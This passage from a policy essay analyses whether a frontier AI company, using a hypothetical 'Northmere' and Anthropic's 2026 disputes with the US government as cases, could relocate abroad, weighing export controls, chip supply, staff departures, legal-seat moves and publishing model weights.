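The same arithmetic shows why the supply of new chips is so important. Suppose Northmere left and kept only the quarter of its compute that is already abroad, while its competitors grew at the world rate:

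| Northmere after leaving | Its compute after two years, compared with a competitor that started level |
|---|---|
| Can buy new chips as fast as its competitors | One quarter |
| Cannot buy new chips | Less than one fortieth |

If Northmere could buy chips freely, it would regain its old level of compute in about 14 months, though its competitors would still have four times as much. But the government could threaten to cut off chipmakers' access to American equipment and software if they supplied Northmere. Woodruff therefore considers the supply chain the bottleneck even for a company that had built heavily abroad. This is the best-supported part of the argument, because nearly all leading AI chips come from one manufacturer that depends on American technology.

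A company under sanctions might also struggle even to pay salaries, because every major international bank wants to do business in the United States. One reader thought the need for American investors would alone be enough to keep AI companies in the country, citing figures of about $340 billion in American venture investment in 2025 against $58 billion in Europe. That gap would matter less to a company that left with Washington's consent, since Americans could keep investing in it.

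### Staff who leave on their own

American employees can generally move abroad and work for whomever they like. A reader noted that foreign AI companies already recruit from American ones without objection from the US government, and gave the example of Mistral, a French developer founded by former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers.

Woodruff accepts that staff can leave, but thinks they could not rebuild a leading company from memory without its intellectual property, money and chips. Woodruff also expects officials to react more strongly to a mass departure than to gradual resignations. It is less clear what they could do. Officials could stop chip sales to the new employer, but the passport rules would not let them keep hundreds of American citizens who had broken no law from leaving the country.

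This objection still applies after the June order. The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using two of the company's models, but it did not stop anyone from resigning or leaving the country. If anything, it gave those employees a reason to go. Afek Shamir, an analyst at the research institute RAND Europe, thought keeping the order in place would be like telling Anthropic to stop developing models (Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*). A government that used such orders to keep a company's technology in the country could lose some of the people who make it.

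### Would Washington use its powers?

The Redwood Research essay compares a leading AI developer leaving the country with the arms maker Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. Woodruff expects weeks of front-page coverage and fears that other companies would follow. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 called American dominance in AI a "national security imperative". Biden's officials had similar aims, and their AI Diffusion Rule required companies to keep at least half of their compute in the United States.

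Readers replied that the Trump administration was making it easier to sell advanced chips to China, which suggested that it was not determined to keep AI at home. Woodruff took this as weak evidence that the administration was more permissive than the essay had assumed, but saw three differences between selling chips and letting a company leave. American chipmakers profit from the sales, while a company's departure would move profits abroad. Officials can argue that chip exports make other countries depend on American suppliers. And the government can stop chip sales later but would find it hard to make a company come back.

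The most persuasive of these points is that a departure is hard to reverse, which gives even a lenient government a reason to act at once. The point about profits is weaker, because a departing developer would still have American shareholders, landlords and suppliers, who would lose money if the government froze its business. Some would probably press for a settlement.

#### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

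The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how harshly officials will treat an American AI developer. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 4 March 2026 the Pentagon formally notified the company that it was a supply-chain risk to national security, which Rosen (2026) describes as unprecedented for an American company. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) notes that the government had historically reserved these labels for Chinese and Russian companies such as Huawei and Kaspersky.

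Courts have split over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and a parallel one under another law. In August a federal court in California ruled that the parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

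Woodruff reasons that if a disagreement over contract terms brought threats of exclusion from defence work, leaving the country would bring something much worse. That is plausible, but the designation is imperfect evidence for it, because refusing to buy from a company is very different from preventing it from leaving. An official who considers Anthropic a danger might also be glad to see it leave.

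The June order is better evidence because it aimed to keep technology from foreigners. Axios observed that the government was now treating Anthropic as too dangerous for both the government and foreigners to use. Officials who distrusted the company still wanted to control who had its models.

Neither case shows how long that determination would last. The government had reasons to settle in June. As Rozenshtein pointed out, a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. To keep a company from leaving, the government might have to maintain its restrictions for years and through a change of president.

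### Offers from abroad

British officials were trying to attract Anthropic before the June order. After the Pentagon dispute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology drew up proposals for a larger London office and a second stock-exchange listing there, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Engadget's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London*. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* adds that the prime minister's office supported the work and that officials planned to present the proposals to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in late May. Neither proposal would have required Anthropic to leave the United States.

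The order made other governments worry mainly about their own access. A European Commission spokesman said such measures should not discriminate against partners (Euronews, 2026). The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said countries should diversify because "it is never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*), but he did not invite Anthropic to Canada.

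Austria went further when its state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, and proposed exploring "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". According to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*, Pröll offered legal certainty, market access, capital and compatible values, but did not explain how the plan would work and acknowledged that people would doubt it was possible. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) points out that the letter could mean a subsidiary, local data storage, a shareholding or something looser. Only a full move would test Woodruff's argument, and a subsidiary would leave Anthropic under American law.

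Virkkunen's office had not responded publicly by 29 June, and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters. Anthropic came closest to replying at a European Parliament hearing on 14 July, when Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff, said the company would keep cooperating with the US government on a "sustainable framework" for customers and governments worldwide. He also welcomed the company's talks with European officials (White, in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*). The committee had asked for Anthropic's head of public policy rather than Greenberg. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member, told Politico that the company "doesn't care about Europe".

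Anthropic has kept expanding abroad without moving its headquarters. In October 2026 it opened an office in Singapore and signed an agreement with the government there on AI safety and model evaluation, according to *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026).

Europe's offer also lacks the computing power that Anthropic most needs. Shamir reports that in May Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month through 2029 to rent computers, while the EU was scaling down its plans for large AI data centres. Shamir suggests that Europe build computing capacity quickly and use it as leverage, since Washington would hesitate to restrict companies that depended on European data centres and customers. A reader of Shamir's article replied that the June order worked because Anthropic obeyed the US government, and that this obedience does not depend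 on where the servers are. That is true while the company remains American, but European data centres would help a company that had already left, provided it could keep them supplied with chips.

Moving to an allied country would not necessarily protect a company. Woodruff expects the United States to limit the diplomatic damage by prosecuting only the company's leaders and denying the company particular American services, such as cloud computing. The United States has pressured allies before. It threatened some over chip controls on China and used sanctions to make European companies comply with its Iran policy. An allied government would have to decide whether hosting one company was worth a similar dispute.

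### Can a company bargain by threatening to leave?

Woodruff concludes that AI companies cannot use relocation as a bargaining chip against regulation, although they have tried it before. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the bloc's planned AI law, but said within days that it had no plans to go. By leaving that market, OpenAI would have lost customers but kept its chips and headquarters. An American developer could also threaten to move from California to Texas, and no federal export power would stop it. A threat to leave the United States is much harder to believe than either of these.

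Such a threat is credible only if the company would be better off carrying it out than accepting the regulation. Suppose a move that the government allowed would cost Northmere 10% of its value, and an attempt that the government blocked would cost it 60%. If *b* is the chance of being blocked, leaving is worthwhile when the regulation would cost more than *10% + 50% × b*:

| Cost of the regulation to Northmere | Leaving is worthwhile if the chance of being blocked is |
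|---|---|
| 5% of its value | Never low enough |
| 20% | Below 20% |
| 30% | Below 40% |
| 50% | Below 80% |

The figures are invented, but they show that an ordinary reporting or testing requirement would not justify a company's leaving even if the government did nothing to stop it, so officials could safely ignore a threat to leave over such a rule.

A company facing much harsher rules would have more reason to leave, but threatening to do so would alert the government. The Commerce Department has shown that it can act quickly, so it could impose export controls on the company's model weights before the company had moved anything. Keeping the plan secret would be safer, but then the company couldn't use it to negotiate.

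Anthropic would find it particularly hard to threaten to leave. In October 2025 its chief executive published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). Asked in February 2026 what he would tell President Trump about the Pentagon dispute, Amodei said "we are patriotic Americans" (Fortune, 2026). When the June order came, Anthropic disputed the government's reasoning but complied, and did not mention moving in its statement. It regained its models by promising to cooperate on security.

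The government's likely response also depends on why it wants to regulate. If Congress limited the training of very powerful models because it feared a catastrophe, the rule might cut a developer's value by half or more, enough to make even a risky departure attractive. But officials who feared such a model in California would have reason to fear it at least as much in London, where they would have less control over it, so they would almost certainly block the move.

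## Departures that happen in part

A frontier AI developer would find it very hard to leave the United States against the government's will, but parts of it could leave separately. Northmere could move only its legal seat, shift its research abroad over several years, lose fifty researchers to a new foreign company, or publish its weights. No general American law requires government consent for any of these.

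### Only the legal seat moves

Suppose Northmere's shareholders exchange their Delaware shares for shares in a new British parent company, and nothing else changes. All 3,000 employees, the weights, the chips and the bank accounts stay where they were. The medical-device maker Medtronic did something similar in 2015, when it bought the Irish company Covidien and became an Irish company but kept its operational headquarters in Minneapolis.

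Officials would have weeks or months of warning, because shareholders must approve the exchange and a company listed in New York must publish the terms before they vote. At Anthropic, the founders' special share would carry such a vote. The company would also no longer be subject to the Delaware law that requires it to balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, so it would have to write a similar duty into its British articles.

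The warning would not help officials much. CFIUS could not review Northmere's exchange if US nationals owned most of the new parent. The president's emergency powers would then be the main way to block it.

The move could make Northmere's ordinary business harder. It would need a licence to share controlled weights with its own parent, and it might lose an exemption under the November 2026 chip rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying users with headquarters in the United States. Northmere's managers would still be in California, so the company could argue that it qualified. Officials might reply that its ultimate parent was now British.

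Moving the legal seat takes no capability out of the United States, but it affects US power over what Northmere builds later. The British parent could own a new London laboratory without an American company in between. The US government would then have less power over that laboratory than over one owned by a Delaware company.

### Growth abroad, year by year

Northmere could also stay American and do most of its growing abroad. Suppose its American staff stays at 2,600 while its foreign offices grow by half each year. Suppose also that its American compute triples each year and its foreign compute quadruples:

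| Years from now | Staff in the United States | Staff abroad | Share of compute abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,600 | 400 | 25% |
| 1 | 2,600 | 600 | 31% |
| 2 | 2,600 | 900 | 37% |
| 3 | 2,600 | 1,350 | 44% |
| 4 | 2,600 | 2,025 | 51% |
| 5 | 2,600 | about 3,040 | 58% |

Most of the compute is abroad after four years and most of the staff after five, though nobody has transferred and no American data centre has closed. The growth abroad would be easy to see from leases, job advertisements and planning applications. But Northmere would not leave on any particular day, so there would be no obvious moment for officials to step in.

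#### What real developers have moved so far

American developers have so far expanded abroad more through offices than through data centres. OpenAI had about 30 researchers in London in February 2026, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026) reported that the London team was contributing to the coding assistant Codex and the GPT-5.2 model. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said staff there would "own key components" of its frontier research.

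Not all staff in foreign offices do research, so total headcount can exaggerate how much research has moved. RTÉ's count of about 200 London employees included sales, policy and customer support staff. OpenAI is adding 200 jobs and an applied AI laboratory in Dublin, which brings its planned hiring in Ireland to 450 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab*). Anthropic has rented 2,500 square metres in Zurich for about 150 people, according to *Anthropic mietet neue Büros für rund 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2026), which relies on the Swiss newspaper Tages-Anzeiger.

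Google has by far the largest research operation abroad, with about 2,000 DeepMind employees in Britain, according to City AM. This shows that an American company can do leading AI research far from its headquarters, though it is not a departure, because DeepMind began in London.

American immigration policy gives developers another reason to hire abroad, since a company that cannot bring an engineer to San Francisco can hire the same person in London or Zurich. In September 2025 the Trump administration introduced a $100,000 fee for some H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreign workers. Courts have blocked its collection, but the government has proposed a separate fee of $103,265, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Anthropic told investors that immigration changes could make it harder to recruit.

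Developers also plan data centres abroad. Anthropic has sought compute specialists in Australia and Japan (The News International, *Anthropic hires 8 for Asia-Pacific data center expansion*, 2026) and reportedly has similar ambitions in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (Udinmwen, *Google is losing veteran infrastructure talent to Anthropic*, 2026). The largest project is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI and other American partners. It would have one gigawatt of capacity, and G42 expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating in 2026 (EconoTimes, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*).

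Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States. A contract with a foreign supplier may not move any compute abroad. In August 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay the London company Nscale $45 billion over six years, but the computers will be in West Virginia (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*). The Carnegie Endowment calls the United States' lead fragile, because power grids, permits and political opposition are slowing projects there while Gulf states offer developers energy and capital.

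#### Which controls apply along the way

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to limiting this kind of growth. Companies could apply for a status that let them build data centres in most countries without a licence for each project. In return, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they had to keep at least 50% of their compute in the United States, no more than 25% outside a group of close allies, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. If Northmere had held this status, it would have broken the 50% requirement in the fourth year of the example. But the government never enforced the rule and has since repealed it.

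The November 2026 chip rule does not set such limits. For the five countries where it adds licence requirements, it includes an exemption that favours companies that keep their headquarters in the United States, but exporters must report shipments that use it. Officials can therefore learn how many chips Northmere is installing in Malaysia or Brazil. Britain is not one of the five, so officials would learn little from the rule about a data centre near London.

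Northmere would keep its American seat, bank accounts and older data centres, and its directors would still have to obey American orders. The American government would have less control over the newest models, because a model that British staff trained in Britain might fall outside American export rules unless it contained enough controlled American code or technology. Britain could review a sale of that model under its own investment law.

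A Chinese developer expanding in the same way would need to obtain approval or make a filing starting with its first investment abroad, and would need a licence for any restricted technology. Xie and colleagues warn that putting more capital into a foreign business, giving it technical support or sharing data with it can bring new requirements later. They also tell companies to check whether running models on computers abroad counts as exporting data or technical services. These rules slow expansion but do not prevent it. ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, for example, has teams in Singapore and the United States.

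### Fifty researchers resign

Suppose fifty of Northmere's senior researchers resign, return their laptops and move to London to found a company, taking only what they remember. They are less than 2% of the staff, but they know which experiments failed and how to run a large training project.

Northmere would learn of this when the researchers resigned, and officials might first read about it in the news. By then neither could do much, because California voids non-compete clauses, the American travel rules would not normally apply, and the Commerce Department has not placed general export controls on training methods. Northmere could still sue over trade secrets if it had evidence that the researchers were using them.

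#### Companies that former staff have founded

Mistral, the best-known European example, began in Paris in April 2023. Its three founders already worked there for Google DeepMind and Meta, which had brought American know-how to France by opening laboratories, so none of the founders had to leave the United States with it. A company that expands abroad therefore makes it easier for its staff to start foreign competitors.

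Former DeepMind staff have since founded several more companies. One is Ineffable Intelligence, a London company started by David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing AI. It aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind those systems and is valued at $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Researchers who had worked on DeepMind's Genie models, which generate simulated worlds, founded Emulate. In September 2026 it was in talks to raise up to $700 million (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*).

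European governments want to provide another destination. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, they have agreed to set up the European Future AI Lab with private partners and more than €1 billion in initial funding, and plan to start it in the second quarter of 2027.

#### How much a small team can rebuild

Mistral's early record is better evidence than investors' enthusiasm of whether these teams can match their former employers. Five months after its founding, Mistral released a model with seven billion weights that beat a Meta model almost twice as large on the tests Mistral reported. By December 2023 it had released another that matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on most of the tests Mistral published. GPT-3.5 was then about a year old, and OpenAI had already replaced it with the much stronger GPT-4. In eight months, Mistral's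 founders had rebuilt a great deal without their old employers' weights, but they had not caught up with the leader. Three years later, Mistral is still not among the developers of the strongest models.

Elon Musk's company xAI got further from a similar start. It began in 2023 with about a dozen people, several of them from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI. In February 2025 it released Grok 3, which rivalled the best models of the time, after building a data centre with more than 100,000 high-end chips. xAI also hired many more people in those two years, and its goals differed from Mistral's, so compute does not explain the whole difference. But the two cases suggest that a small expert team can approach the frontier quickly if it has enough chips, and will probably trail without them.

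Northmere's fifty researchers would have trouble buying that many chips. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the $700 million that Emulate sought would pay for about 40,000 of them for a year, with nothing left for salaries. That is around 2% of the compute Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI. The researchers' access to chips would also depend on where they settled. A start-up headquartered in Singapore would not qualify for the exemption in the November 2026 chip rule, so its supplier would need a licence, but a London start-up's supplier would not.

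Better methods could reduce the need for chips. Metis, another London company led by a former DeepMind researcher, is trying to develop AI that needs less compute, according to Tech.eu's *Former Google DeepMind top researcher launches London “compute-efficient” AI company* (2026). If this worked at the frontier, departing researchers would be much more valuable, and chip controls would constrain them less.

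#### Fifty researchers in China

If fifty senior researchers at a Chinese developer tried to leave the country together, they might not reach the airport. If reports of China's travel restrictions are right, some would need permission for any trip abroad, and their employer might already have their passports. Officials could learn of the plan when several people from one team asked to travel at about the same time. U.S. officials would not receive such requests.

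Chinese controls could also apply to the researchers' money. The 2026 outbound investment rules cover individual residents, so a resident who used personal savings to found a company abroad would be making an outbound investment. When the rules appeared, Xie and colleagues said that detailed provisions for individuals were still to come.

### The company publishes its weights

If Northmere put its newest model's weights on a public website, anyone in the world could copy them within hours. Published material generally falls outside the export rules, and even the AI Diffusion Rule did not control open models. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* says the control on weights covers certain advanced "closed-weight" models, meaning those whose developers do not release the weights.

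Commerce would have to act before publication. It could send Northmere a letter requiring a licence for the model, and officials might know enough to do so if Northmere had shown them the model in advance. Northmere could reply that the First Amendment protects its right to publish. Courts have not settled whether that protection covers model weights, and a company that published while it waited for an answer would risk prosecution.

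An order issued after publication would come too late. In 2013 the American group Defense Distributed posted plans for a 3D-printable gun. The State Department had the group take them down within days, but people had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times, and copies continued to circulate.

Chip controls would do little to stop foreigners from running the published model. Holding a two-terabyte model in memory would take 25 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and running it comfortably would take a few more. Serving millions of customers would take far more chips, but a foreign laboratory or intelligence service might need only a few copies of the model.

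The weights contain the model's capabilities but only part of Northmere's know-how. Foreign developers could adapt the model to new tasks or train their own models on its answers, but they would lack Northmere's training data, training code and records of failed experiments. Northmere would keep its staff and computers, and the published model would become less valuable as newer ones appeared. But Northmere could never withdraw it, even if someone later found a dangerous use for it.

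### Which routes carry the most

The four routes compare as follows under American law in December 2026:

| What Northmere does | Time needed | When officials could first notice | Capability that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only its legal seat | Months | Before the shareholder vote | None |
| Grows mainly abroad | Four or five years in the example | From the first lease, but with no clear moment to act | Eventually most of it |
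| Loses fifty researchers | Weeks | When they resign | The skill to build a strong model, if someone supplies the chips |
| Publishes its weights | Hours | When the files appear, unless Northmere warns them | One complete model, which loses value with time |

Gradual growth abroad is the most serious kind of partial departure for a government that wants to keep AI development at home, because it can eventually move people, chips and new models together. It is also the easiest to see and leaves the most time to respond. But responding would be politically difficult, because officials would have to restrict a successful American company for opening offices and data centres in friendly countries, long before anyone could say it had left.

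Resignations and publication are quick and generally lawful, but each transfers only part of what a developer needs. Together they would transfer more. If Northmere published its weights, the fifty researchers in London could download the model they had helped to build and start improving it the same day, subject to its licence. They would have the model and much of the knowledge behind it without having taken any files. The US government could then constrain them mainly by restricting the chips they needed to train its successor.
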